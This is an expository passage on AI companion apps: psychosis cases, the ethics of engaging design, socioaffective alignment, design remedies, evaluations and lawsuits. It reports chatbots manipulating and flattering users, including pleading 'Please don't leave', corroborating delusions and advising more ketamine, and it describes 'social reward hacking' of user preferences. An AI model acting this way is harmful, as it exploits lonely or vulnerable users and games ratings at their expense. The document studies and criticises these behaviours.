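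Researchers can use psychiatric records to find possible cases of harm from chatbots without relying on people to volunteer their stories. Olsen and colleagues, whom Moore's team cite, searched a large set of Danish case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, reviewed records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee because most earlier evidence was case reports, opinion pieces and simulations. Such reviews miss any patient whose doctor didn't ask about chatbots or didn't write down the answer.

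OpenAI can search a far larger population. In October 2025, alongside its estimate of emotional attachment, it reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Any group as large as ChatGPT's users would include many such cases even if none of its members had used a chatbot, so the estimate doesn't show how many people ChatGPT made ill or made worse.

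### Cause or selection

Vulnerable people may also seek out chatbots. Someone who is becoming suspicious of friends and can't sleep may turn to a chatbot because it is available at three in the morning and rarely argues. In that case the illness would lead to the heavy use.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began spending most evenings alone with an AI only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and started treatment. The chatbot might have slowed his recovery, but it is unlikely to have started the illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, another 2026 case report, treats the chatbot as one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. Drugs may have mattered in Torres's case too, since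 he was already taking ketamine when the chatbot advised him to take more.

Delusions have also long drawn on the technology of their time. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients in earlier decades believed radio or television was sending them messages. The comparison doesn't show that chatbots are harmless, because a radio can't answer a listener's questions or agree that the broadcast was meant for him.

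Selection and harm can easily occur together. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's existing vulnerability interacts with the chatbot's flattery and false statements. That seems more plausible than selection or harm alone, but it is still a proposal. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has yet established a causal link.

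Researchers could link people's chat histories, with their consent, to their medical records and check whether symptoms or heavy chatbot use came first. Timing alone could mislead, because people often withdraw and sleep badly long before anyone diagnoses psychosis. Researchers would also need to compare heavy chatbot users with people at similar risk who don't use chatbots heavily, for example among patients who have recovered from a first episode.

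Random assignment would be more convincing, and AI companies already use it in their A/B tests of new versions. If the versions differed mainly in how much they flattered people, selection couldn't explain a difference in the number who later showed signs of delusion. With a million users in each group and OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, about 700 people in the more flattering group would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If the less flattering version prevented a fifth of those cases, its group would have 560, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

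A flattering chatbot might encourage people to talk more about delusions they already had, so researchers would have to check outcomes outside the chat, such as hospital admissions. A company couldn't ethically give people a more flattering model just to see whether it harmed them, but it could move users to a less flattering model gradually, in random order, and compare those who already had it with those still waiting.

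## What, if anything, makes engaging design wrong

People can agree on exactly what a feature does to users and still disagree about whether a company should build it. Suppose the nurse tells her companion at midnight that she is going to bed, and it replies, "Please don't leave. I get lonely without you." She stays another twenty minutes. Popular companion apps often answer a goodbye with appeals like this. Many people would find the reply distasteful, but they might give different reasons, and which other features they would also have to object to depends on the reason.

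### Manipulation

The most common charge is manipulation, which philosophers usually place between rational persuasion and coercion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes persuasion as relying on honest and rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. If the companion reminded the nurse that she had wanted to finish a job application that night, it would give her a reason she could check and reject. Coercion leaves someone with no acceptable choice, whereas the nurse can close the app.

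What lies between the two is harder to define. One influential definition treats manipulation as hidden influence. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) applies this to chatbots that pursue an aim the user hasn't agreed to and has no reason to suspect, such as keeping her as a user. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that guilt trips and nagging are hard to miss, and people still call them manipulative. One woman whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed had to explain herself over and over because her companion openly accused her of being unfaithful.

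Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery, which gives someone a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or as pressure, which makes refusing unpleasant but not impossible. The nurse's companion tricks her by making her feel guilty about hurting something that probably can't be hurt, and pressures her by making it seem unkind to go to bed. The reply's purpose may also be hidden, if the company kept the reply because it made sessions longer.

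The charge of manipulation fits the plea much better than it fits a warm tone. Dressing up for a date, an example from the encyclopedia, also influences people without giving them a reason, and it would be odd to call that manipulation. But people in the four-week British trial became most attached to an AI that was merely friendly, so anyone who thinks the attachment itself is the problem needs another argument.

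Intent is also in question, since a language model may not have any. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy, so a plea that nobody planned might not count. The philosopher Michael Klenk, whose view the encyclopedia discusses, instead counts influence as manipulative when the influencer doesn't care whether it gives people good reasons. By this standard, a team that runs an A/B test and picks the farewell with the longest sessions, without asking why people stayed, is negligent even if no one wrote the plea.

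Philosophers disagree about why manipulation is wrong. Twenty minutes of lost sleep is a small harm, so harm can't be the whole explanation. Many say that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to govern her own life. Sarah Buss objects that the victim still makes her own choice, and that romance involves a lot of manipulation that people may reasonably welcome. Another explanation fits this case better, that manipulators treat people as devices to operate. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator uses reasons as "causal levers", and a company that tests several farewells to see which one keeps people longest does almost exactly that.

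A good cause doesn't fully excuse manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who manipulates a woman into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. He may be right to do it, but an honest way of helping her would have been better. By the same reasoning, a companion shouldn't try to get the nurse to sleep by claiming it will be sad if she stays up, when it could just tell her the time.

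### Time and attachment without benefit

A simpler objection is that engaging design takes up people's time and makes them attached without improving their lives. This objection depends more on evidence than the others do. The longer trials mostly found small average effects on wellbeing, so the main harm to a typical user may be the lost time. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and Varela Castro, 2025) traces how such products could reduce autonomy and damage human relationships, but it calls its map of causes and effects speculative.

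The argument also depends on what counts as a benefit. If the nurse enjoys her twenty minutes, she has gained something even if it doesn't show up on a depression questionnaire. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues distinguish this direct benefit from flourishing, by which they mean growing into the person one wants to be. An assistant that takes her side against her manager every night may comfort her but also keep her from noticing that she is sometimes unfair, and a month-long trial would probably miss that effect.

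Some critics would object even if users flourished. *AI Companions Can Give Support, But Distort What A Relationship Really Is*, a philosopher's essay in Religion Unplugged, argues that close relationships get their meaning partly from limits on people's time, because choosing one person means giving up others. An AI companion gives up nothing by staying with the nurse until one in the morning. No experiment can establish whether that makes its attention worth less. The argument seems reasonable when applied to marriage but somewhat excessive as an objection to a bedtime chat.

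### Simulated care

People normally expect speakers to mean what they say. Heesen (2026), in *Considerations on AI-imitations of Humans from an Ethical Perspective*, argues that companions misuse this expectation for their makers' purposes. "I get lonely without you" is false if the system feels nothing. "Please don't leave" is a request, so it can't be false, but it implies that somebody wants the user to stay.

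But if the nurse treats all this as make-believe, nobody has deceived her. For this reason, Shevlin thinks it may be "too hasty" to call all such systems deceptive.

Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, makes an objection that doesn't depend on deception. In the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Cyrano hides beneath Roxane's balcony and feeds Christian the words to woo her. Lange argues that even if Roxane knew this, she couldn't hold Christian to words that weren't his, and she couldn't reach Cyrano by speaking to Christian. A companion's user is in much the same position. The company decides how the companion behaves, but inside the conversation the user can only complain to the companion.

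Lange combines this with an argument about reliance. Suppose a financial adviser spends months winning a client's trust, and the client comes to depend on her. The adviser can't then excuse herself by saying she made no formal promise, and a disclaimer in the contract doesn't cancel the expectations her behaviour created. In the same way, a company that builds memory, warmth and apparent commitment into a product takes on duties, which remain despite its terms of service and the user's knowledge that she is talking to an AI. Lange concludes that it is wrong to encourage such reliance while keeping the power to change the companion at will, although other considerations can outweigh this.

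On this view, the plea is a request that the nurse be loyal to a character the company could delete tomorrow. Lange's objection would not apply to a companion that ran on her own computer, under her control, even if it used the same words.

The weak point in Lange's argument is the factual assumption that the design creates expectations of commitment even in people who know they are talking to an AI. The grief of some Replika users after the 2023 update supports this assumption, but in the American survey of people who use AI socially, many more described AI as just a tool than as something like a friend.

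### Loneliness and youth

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position, and it can happen even when the deal leaves that person better off. Lange points out that a companion's maker helps create the attachment it profits from. A doctor, by contrast, usually doesn't cause the illness that makes a patient dependent. The user also has no comparable hold over the companion because, as Manzini and colleagues observe, an AI has no feelings to manipulate in return. The user's anger or disappointment therefore can't restrain it as it might restrain a friend.

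Pataranutaporn and Mahari, in *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, ask whether people can meaningfully consent to a relationship with an AI when for many the alternative is "nothing at all". A patient with only one possible treatment can still meaningfully consent to it, but having only one option gives the seller more power, which it can abuse. If the housebound man has nobody else to talk to, that is a reason to let him keep Replika, and also a reason not to charge him extra for an affectionate goodnight or plead with him when he tries to stop.

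The argument about children is simpler. On the account that Manzini and colleagues use, valid consent requires the capacity to decide, freedom from control by others, and enough information. Young children lack the capacity, and teenagers are still developing it. An objection to a companion that begs a 13-year-old to stay therefore does not depend on proof that it harms most 13-year-olds. It is harder to say how far to respect a 16-year-old's judgement, and people disagree about this in areas unrelated to AI.

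### When the assistant changes what its user wants

Most of these arguments appeal at some point to what the user would want. That standard can shift, because months of conversation with an assistant can change what she wants.

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the usual methods treat a person's goals as fixed, when a close relationship with an AI can change both what people want and how they judge what they get. The paper uses "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning an AI with a person's goals while accounting for how the AI and the person's social and emotional life affect each other.

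In an example with invented numbers, the nurse at first rates an evening with her friend at 8 out of 10 and an evening with her assistant at 5, so she sees her friend. After six months of easy, flattering conversation with the assistant, she finds her friend tiring. She now rates the friend at 4 and the assistant at 7, and stays in. Staying in is the better choice by her new preferences but the worse one by her old preferences. A company that trains on ratings will record the assistant's rise from 5 to 7 as an improvement.

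Kirk and colleagues call the harmful version of this "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. The social version uses emotional cues to shape people's preferences and perceptions, which raises ratings or lengthens conversations but harms their long-term wellbeing. The plea at midnight is a crude example. An assistant that slowly made the nurse need reassurance and then supplied it would be worse, even though each of its messages might seem unobjectionable.

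Some developers seem happy to encourage strong attachment. Kirk and colleagues cite Replika's chief executive, who described something that is always there and never criticises. She then asked, "how can you not fall in love with that?"

They don't offer a formula for resolving the conflicts this creates within a person, such as between comfort tonight and growth later, or between time with an AI and time with friends, but they suggest helping users recognise patterns they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Suppose the app told the nurse, on a quiet Sunday afternoon, that it had begged her to stay on nine nights that month and that she had stayed for three hours in total. If she would rather it stopped, the begging is a pattern she doesn't endorse.

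But by then the assistant may already have influenced her answer. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell a legitimate change of preference from undue influence. Teachers and spouses also change what people want, and people are often grateful for it. It might help to ask the nurse before she starts using the assistant, while she is using it, and after a few weeks without it. If she gives the same answer each time, the assistant probably didn't create it. If her answers differ, somebody has to decide which one counts, and they can't settle that by collecting more data.

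### The case for leaving users alone

Adults are entitled to choose comfort for its own sake. Nobody asks people who watch television every evening to show that it has improved their mental health. The housebound man knows that Replika is a program, and he may like it for that reason. Manzini and colleagues accept that some people turn to an AI because it isn't human.

Creating need isn't always wrong either. Husbands and wives need each other, often unequally, and sometimes beg each other not to go. Some people also have few alternatives. Shevlin cites a Replika user who needed the app because they were about to harm themselves and had no "real people" to talk to. He also cites a study in which most regular users thought Replika had improved their relationships and self-esteem. Regular users are the people most likely to be satisfied, but critics still need a better reason than distaste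 to dismiss their testimony.

The idea of reflective preferences can invite paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. If a critic insists that the housebound man wouldn't want Replika if he thought clearly, the man can hardly prove otherwise, because the critic can treat anything he says in its favour as a sign of his attachment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar complaint by Sarah Skwire about a book on manipulative marketing by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. She suggested that they called the practices manipulative because they found the customers' choices too irrational to explain in any other way. Critics can then override people's autonomy in the name of protecting it, especially when those people are outside the elite.

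Restrictions may also add to the stigma around AI companions. People close to an AI companion often face shame, according to Justice Everywhere's *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*. Rules that treat them as deluded would give them another reason to hide the relationship. McStay and Bakir (2025), in *The Moral Threshold of AI Companionship and Desired Governance*, surveyed 2,073 UK adults and found significant concern about emotional dependency, although respondents also saw that companions could reduce loneliness. That concern is a reason to investigate, but it isn't evidence of harm, and some of it may reflect the same stigma.

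These are strong arguments against banning companions or forcing them to be cold, but much weaker as a defense of the plea. The housebound man chose company, and an app that wished him goodnight instead would still provide it. A wife who says "don't go" is lonely herself and has to live with the result if she says it too often, while a company can try different versions of the plea on a million people and keep whichever works best. Most of the objection no longer applies when someone deliberately sets up a clingy character for a story, because the plea is then part of what he asked for.

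Better evidence would settle only some of these disagreements. If a five-year trial found that AI companions made lonely people happier, the welfare argument against them would mostly fail, but Heesen could still object to the simulated care and Lange to the company's power. If the trial found moderate harm, many defenders would answer that adults are also allowed to drink and ride motorcycles. Whether users understand what they are talking to and whether they have anyone else are factual questions, but the answers vary from user to user.

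### Who is responsible

Several companies may share responsibility for one companion. A developer trains the language model, and a deployer, which may be a different company, gives it a personality, decides what it remembers and sends the notifications. If training made the model discourage people from leaving, the developer is partly to blame. But the deployer decided to sell it and could have tested how it responds to a goodbye. Similarly, if Lange's financial adviser follows a script that her firm wrote to win clients' trust, the firm owes those clients something, regardless of what she owes them.

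Lange extends a weaker version of this duty to general-purpose assistants. Once a company can foresee that people will use its assistant for companionship, it should either steer them away from that or accept the obligations that come with it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly acknowledged such use, so they can't claim they didn't foresee it. But steering people away has a drawback, because the nurse may not want her assistant to change the subject when she is upset.

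Users have responsibilities as well. Manzini and colleagues note that a relationship that is good for the user may still be inappropriate if it leads him to neglect people who depend on him. Someone who writes a possessive character and publishes it for others is partly responsible for its design. But people are responsible only for what they can control, and a user has little control over a reply that a company has already tested on many other users.

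### What an appropriate relationship requires

Manzini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set a deliberately low bar. They ask only what would make a relationship between a user and an assistant inappropriate, and leave people free to decide what else they want from it. They take four values from human relationships:

| Value | What it requires | What would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | The relationship does the user some good, and the burdens don't consistently outweigh it | Dangerous advice that she follows because she trusts the assistant |
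| Flourishing | She has room to become the person she wants to be | Agreeing with every complaint she makes about her manager |
| Autonomy | She makes informed decisions that nobody else controls | Using her attachment to keep her from logging off |
| Care | Developers take responsibility for needs that people rely on the assistant to meet | Withdrawing navigation help from a visually impaired user without helping him to replace it |

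They conclude that developers shouldn't deliberately design assistants to create emotional dependence, for example by having them claim to have missed the user, and should test for unintended dependence. They suggest that developers could learn from therapists, who are friendly but keep some emotional distance. The comparison is limited because a therapist usually hopes that the client will eventually stop coming, while a company that sells subscriptions earns more the longer a user stays.

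They also warn against assistants that decide for people what is good for them. If the nurse has asked for help keeping in touch with friends, her assistant can reasonably suggest that she call one instead of chatting with it. If she has never asked, the same suggestion every night would be nagging.

The framework is less useful when its values conflict, as when the most comforting answer isn't the one that would help the user grow. Manzini and colleagues leave such cases largely to context. They also acknowledge that they draw on Western philosophy and that comparisons with human relationships may not always hold.

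Unlike an AI companion, a friend can walk away. Weijers (2025), in *Captive friends*, argues that an AI's inability to leave doesn't rule out friendship but may harm the user's character. Weijers would require companions to be able to end a relationship after warning the user and trying to fix the problem, although the user could start again with a new companion. Losing the companion could be a severe penalty for the housebound man, who has spent every evening with it.

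## Design changes and whether they work

Developers could address many of these objections without withdrawing companions or making them cold. But they have published few tests of their changes, so much of the evidence comes from experiments on something similar.

### Goodbyes, breaks and limits

The simplest change is for the companion to say goodbye and stop when the user wants to leave. The farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues provide direct evidence for this, as people left much sooner after a neutral goodbye than after a cliffhanger. The wellbeing app Flourish already lets users leave without trying to keep them, and they lose nothing, since anyone who wants to keep talking still can. But the change saves only about a minute per conversation, and it doesn't help people who become absorbed in a story and never reach the goodbye.

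Break reminders can reach those people. ChatGPT shows these reminders more often to teenagers than to adults, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*, but OpenAI has not published figures on how many people stop when they see one. On TikTok, a similar reminder barely reduced use. In October 2024, NPR reported on internal TikTok documents revealed through a lawsuit by Kentucky. TikTok had tested a prompt that appeared after 60 minutes and that teenagers could dismiss, and their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. A timed reminder also wouldn't reach the nurse, who opens her assistant for five minutes every evening out of habit.

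Limits that the software enforces work better, at least when people choose their own, as they did in *Digital Addiction*. Parents who link their ChatGPT account to their child's can set Quiet Hours when the child can't use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

Enforced limits on chatbot use can cut someone off in the middle of a crisis, which is rarely a concern with a video feed. Users locked out of one chatbot can also open another, much as people who gave up Instagram switched to other apps.

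A pause may do more good if it asks the user to make a decision. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes six ways of slowing people down so that they rely on a chatbot less blindly. The researchers were not trying to reduce use, and they dropped ideas that only got in the way, such as random capital letters and shaking text. A similar design for overuse might ask the student at ten in the evening when she wants to stop, and then enforce that time. That would be closer to the limits that worked in *Digital Addiction* than to a prompt she can dismiss at two in the morning.

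### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Some laws now require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not human. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in February 2026 that this may not work and could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their case, which has three parts:

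- Most people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to, and they become attached anyway.
- People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person who might judge them or gossip. Confiding brings people closer, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment.
- A lonely user may feel worse on being told that the one thing that comforts her isn't human. In extreme cases, the researchers fear, this could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

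The first point, that users already know the chatbot isn't human, has the most support. The women Feng and colleagues interviewed had built their own companions, and teenagers on Reddit described guilt towards characters they knew were not real. The second point is more speculative and hard to reconcile with the first, because it is unclear why telling users what they already know would make them confide more.

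The third has some anecdotal support. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman who told her companion that she felt sad to be venting to an AI, because it seemed she had nobody else. The thought clearly hurt her, though no reminder had prompted it.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo wrote an opinion paper, and they accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts. A notice at the start of a chat about homework probably upsets nobody, and it may help a child who is unsure. The same notice in the middle of a conversation about a bereavement might upset someone. A trial could settle much of this by randomly varying when the reminder appears and asking people about their mood and attachment over several weeks.

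### Less warmth and fewer claims of feeling

Making a companion less warm should reduce attachment, but a small reduction in warmth could increase it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so a company that toned a gushing companion down to merely friendly might make it harder to give up. A fully businesslike default would avoid this. It would also hurt the product less than companies may fear, since people in that trial found cold versions about as helpful as warm ones and came to like the cold ones more over the month.

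People who already have an AI companion may bring their attachment to a new chatbot. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li et al., 2025), 110 companion users talked once a week to a generic chatbot with no designed personality. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their impressions of the two began to converge. Their view of their own companion also strongly predicted their view of the chatbot. This suggests that personality is only part of what these users respond to. The study doesn't show that a plain persona is useless, because it included neither a warmer chatbot for comparison nor people new to AI companions.

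Cold replies can also hurt users. Nguyen and colleagues quote a man who told his Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it responded by asking for his name. He was heartbroken and demanded that it pretend to be human for once. A better answer would have had to address what he said, though it needn't have claimed to share his pain.

In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. It automatically places users there if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The rules build on principles from OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). The model must not talk romantically to teenagers, foster emotional dependence, or suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. It also may not call itself a friend or, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), use terms of endearment.

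Nobody has published a test of whether these rules make teenagers less attached. OpenAI released new evaluations for under-18s, but the areas it lists (self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content) do not include emotional dependence.

The rules also apply only to what the companion says. In the chats that Nguyen and colleagues studied, users often invented an inner life for the companion. One user asked an AI for stories about its "life as a spy" and offered to listen to its experiences.

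### Memory, portable histories and endings

Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that users be able to control what a companion remembers and take their data elsewhere, and that they get technical and emotional support when they leave. These proposals are more about users' control than their attachment. Memory on its own changed little in the British trial, so deleting it may not weaken a bond much. But a sixteen-year-old has good reason to want to delete something private they told a chatbot at thirteen.

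If users could take their histories to another provider, the nurse whose assistant stores her shifts and bills could switch without missing a payment. This would help less with a lost companion, because the companion's manner came largely from the model rather than the history. Users could also carry an unhealthy relationship over to a new app, but that is a poor reason to make switching hard for everyone else.

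Companies will sometimes withdraw a companion regardless of what its users want. When the app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to earlier research cited by Nguyen and colleagues. *"Death" of a Chatbot* draws on the psychology of ambiguous loss, in which someone is neither fully present nor fully gone, as when a relative has dementia. A companion that keeps its name but behaves differently after an update fits that description well.

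Companies could provide advance notice, a copy of the chats and a chance to say goodbye at little cost. It is less clear whether a farewell helps. Kirk and colleagues let people choose whether to say goodbye, so comparing those who did with those who didn't wouldn't be a fair test of its effect. In Chen and Hiniker's interviews, a farewell conversation made one woman doubt her decision to leave.

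### What the companies promise

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant not to escalate emotional closeness on its own initiative, and gives sample replies. If a user mentions feeling lonely tonight, the assistant may say it is sorry, offer to talk and ask what would help, but it may not say that it wishes it could hold the user or that talking to them makes it happy. If a user wants to give up on friends who never understand, the assistant should suggest telling them so or talking to somebody else the user trusts, rather than offer itself as the alternative.

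Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar aim. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People go back to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, it can provide that support while showing that it cares about their having other sources.

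Pointing people towards others is sensible, but it can fail someone who can't get that help. In the chats that Nguyen and colleagues studied, one AI companion encouraged a woman to see a therapist. She answered that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. In a case like this, the companion needs to offer an alternative, such as a free service or a particular friend she could ring.

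OpenAI also says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The effect of this commitment depends heavily on how "non-beneficial" is interpreted, because someone has to decide which time benefits the user.

### What the models do

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. It usually writes the document up to three months ahead of what the models can do, and training sometimes teaches them the wrong thing.

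In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 short conversations that they wrote to test whether models met 225 specific Model Spec requirements. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o, the model behind the sycophancy episode of 2025, complied 72% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 84% and 87% for two later models.

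These figures provide little evidence about attachment. They cover the whole document, with fewer than three conversations per requirement on average, and Guo and Wolfe give no separate score for the rules on emotional closeness. The prompts are simple everyday ones, though Guo and Wolfe plan to add longer conversations. An assistant could refuse to flirt in a two-line test but start flirting after a month of use. Testing replies also cannot check the promise about time-on-site, because it concerns what OpenAI rewards in training.

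In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. Search Engine Journal reports that an update that month cut replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. The figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations and from clinicians who reviewed the replies. The model's replies improved, but this doesn't show that users became less dependent, since a user can keep reading good suggestions to call a friend without ever calling.

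### What to measure instead of time

A company that stops judging its assistant by time spent still needs a way to choose between versions. It could use delayed ratings, for example by asking a nurse two weeks later whether the assistant's advice about her manager helped. By then she knows more than she did when she clicked thumbs-up. But the outcome also depended on the manager, and she may have forgotten what the assistant said. Delayed ratings can also reward flattery, because if the assistant convinced her that she was in the right, she may still be grateful for it.

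Another option is to ask people, ideally when they aren't using the product, whether on reflection they would like to spend more time on it, less, or about the same. Their answers are weaker evidence than their choices, since many people will say they ought to use any screen less. A company could therefore offer everyone an optional daily limit and compare how many users of each version set one below their current use. The difficulty from the ethical debate remains, though, because months with an assistant may have changed what its user wants.

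Wellbeing surveys measure what matters most, but they need many participants to detect small effects. An experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. That is 6,400 people per group for a difference of 0.05, and 40,000 for 0.02. ChatGPT has enough users for this, but a small companion app may not. The survey would also have to run for months, while companies release new models every few weeks.

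Even a large survey can mislead if unhappy users leave before it is taken. Suppose version A's users rate their lives at 6.8 out of 10 on average. Of every 100 people using version B, 90 rate their lives at 7 and 10 at 3, for an average of 6.6. If those 10 quit and the company surveys only current users, B averages 7.0 and looks better than A. The remedy is to survey everyone assigned to each version, including those who quit, though they are the hardest to reach.

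Any of these measures would become less reliable if used as a training target. An assistant rewarded for users' satisfaction after two weeks might learn to tell them how much progress they were making. Meta's researchers ran into this problem with signals from users. It would be safer to keep at least one measure out of training and use it to check the results.

### Detecting overreliance in conversations

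Developers could also look for signs of trouble in users' conversations. Nguyen and colleagues listed 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, which they define as reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. They listed 35 possible harms separately so that they could check how often the behaviours and harms occurred together. Five of the researchers then labelled 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out pure roleplay.

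At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of the histories, and a harm linked to the AI appeared in 12 of them (10.5%). The 63% is not the share of users who rely on AI too much, because the most common behaviour was sharing details of one's private life, which people also do in everyday conversation. Five histories contained 61% of all the user messages that showed any of the behaviours.

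The team then tested whether three openly available language models could find the same behaviours. They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged messages that showed the behaviour) and recall R (the share of messages showing the behaviour that were flagged) as 2PR/(P + R). A perfect detector scores 1. They required an F1 of at least 0.70 and set a second threshold for accuracy across both kinds of message. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up met both thresholds. The table shows seven of these behaviours.

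| Behaviour | Times labelled | Histories | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing private life | 608 | 35 | 0.85 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 0.70 |
| Depending on the AI for comfort | 178 | 16 | 0.78 |
| Letting the AI judge emotional questions | 87 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Saying that only the AI meets one's needs | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Saying one needn't talk to other people | 5 | 5 | 0 |
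| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two failures were on the behaviours closest to social withdrawal and overuse. These were also the rarest behaviours, so the test is weak evidence of whether a detector could learn them. A company wouldn't need a language model to spot compulsive return, because its own logs record how often someone opens the app.

The scores would also fall in real use. One message in five in the test sets showed the behaviour being detected, but only about 1.4% of users' messages overall showed dependence on the AI for comfort. A detector with 80% precision and recall in the test wrongly flags 5% of messages without the behaviour. Among 10,000 real messages, it would catch 112 of the 140 that show dependence and wrongly flag about 490 others, so fewer than one flag in five would be right. The real share of correct flags might be higher, since the researchers deliberately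 made half of the test messages without the behaviour hard to tell from those with it. They warn against reading their scores as estimates of real-world precision.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that companies should respond to patterns that recur and build up rather than to single messages, starting with gentler steps. Their detectors don't yet track such patterns. Each one judges a single message using up to five messages on either side, so something else would have to add up the flags over weeks. There is also less data on long relationships than the total of 50,000 messages might suggest. Among the 63 people in the wider donated set whose files had usable dates, half had histories spanning no more than a few hours.

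Counting each user's flags over a month would help reduce the false alarms, because a user with thirty flags is much more likely to be in difficulty than a user with one. The company would then have to decide how to respond. The obvious options are a break reminder, a less warm tone or a suggestion that the user talk to someone else, but none of these has yet been tested on people who are already dependent.

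## Laws, lawsuits and regulatory proposals

Courts and legislatures are acting before better evidence about these remedies is available. Families and state governments are suing chatbot companies over harm they blame on the chatbots' design. A few American states require reminders and safety procedures. China has regulated emotional dependence on AI since July 2026, and the European Union is considering two laws that would address some of the same issues.

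### How a design can be a defect

Section 230 is a weaker defence for a chatbot company than for a social network, because the company's model, not another user, writes the replies. A plaintiff in a typical American product liability case must still show that the chatbot is a product, that some part of its design is defective, and that the defect caused the injury. The chatbot must count as a product because the strict rules on defects developed around things like cars and power tools and generally don't cover services or ideas.

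Courts use two tests for a defect, depending on the state. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a safer design was feasible and the harm it would have prevented outweighs the added expense and any loss of usefulness.

A companion app that begs users not to leave could instead use a neutral goodbye, a safer design already used by the wellbeing app Flourish. In a hypothetical example, the app has a million users, and the change would cost the company $1 million a year and reduce the number of users seriously harmed each year from 30 to 20. If each injury is valued at $500,000, the change would prevent $5 million of harm a year, more than it costs, so the begging is a defect. If the change would protect only one person a year, it would prevent $500,000 of harm,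 less than it costs, so the company would win.

Juries seldom see such exact figures, but the lawyers are arguing about the same quantities. The most important one for chatbots is how many injuries a safer design would prevent, which is unknown. The farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues measured extra minutes and messages, not injuries.

Causation is especially hard to prove when a user has died by suicide. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the link between the defendant's conduct and the death, though they make exceptions. A company can also point to an earlier illness or trouble at home, as Meta did in Los Angeles.

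### The Character.AI cases and Raine v. OpenAI

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case in October 2024, against Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February after months of conversations with characters on the app. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to pass for real people and had drawn her son into a harmful dependence on them. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects its characters' output.

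In May 2025 the federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She allowed product liability claims about the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not claims about the ideas that characters expressed. The judge in the Los Angeles trial had similarly separated design from content. That separation is harder to make with a chatbot, because a message pleading with the user not to leave is both content and a way of keeping the user there.

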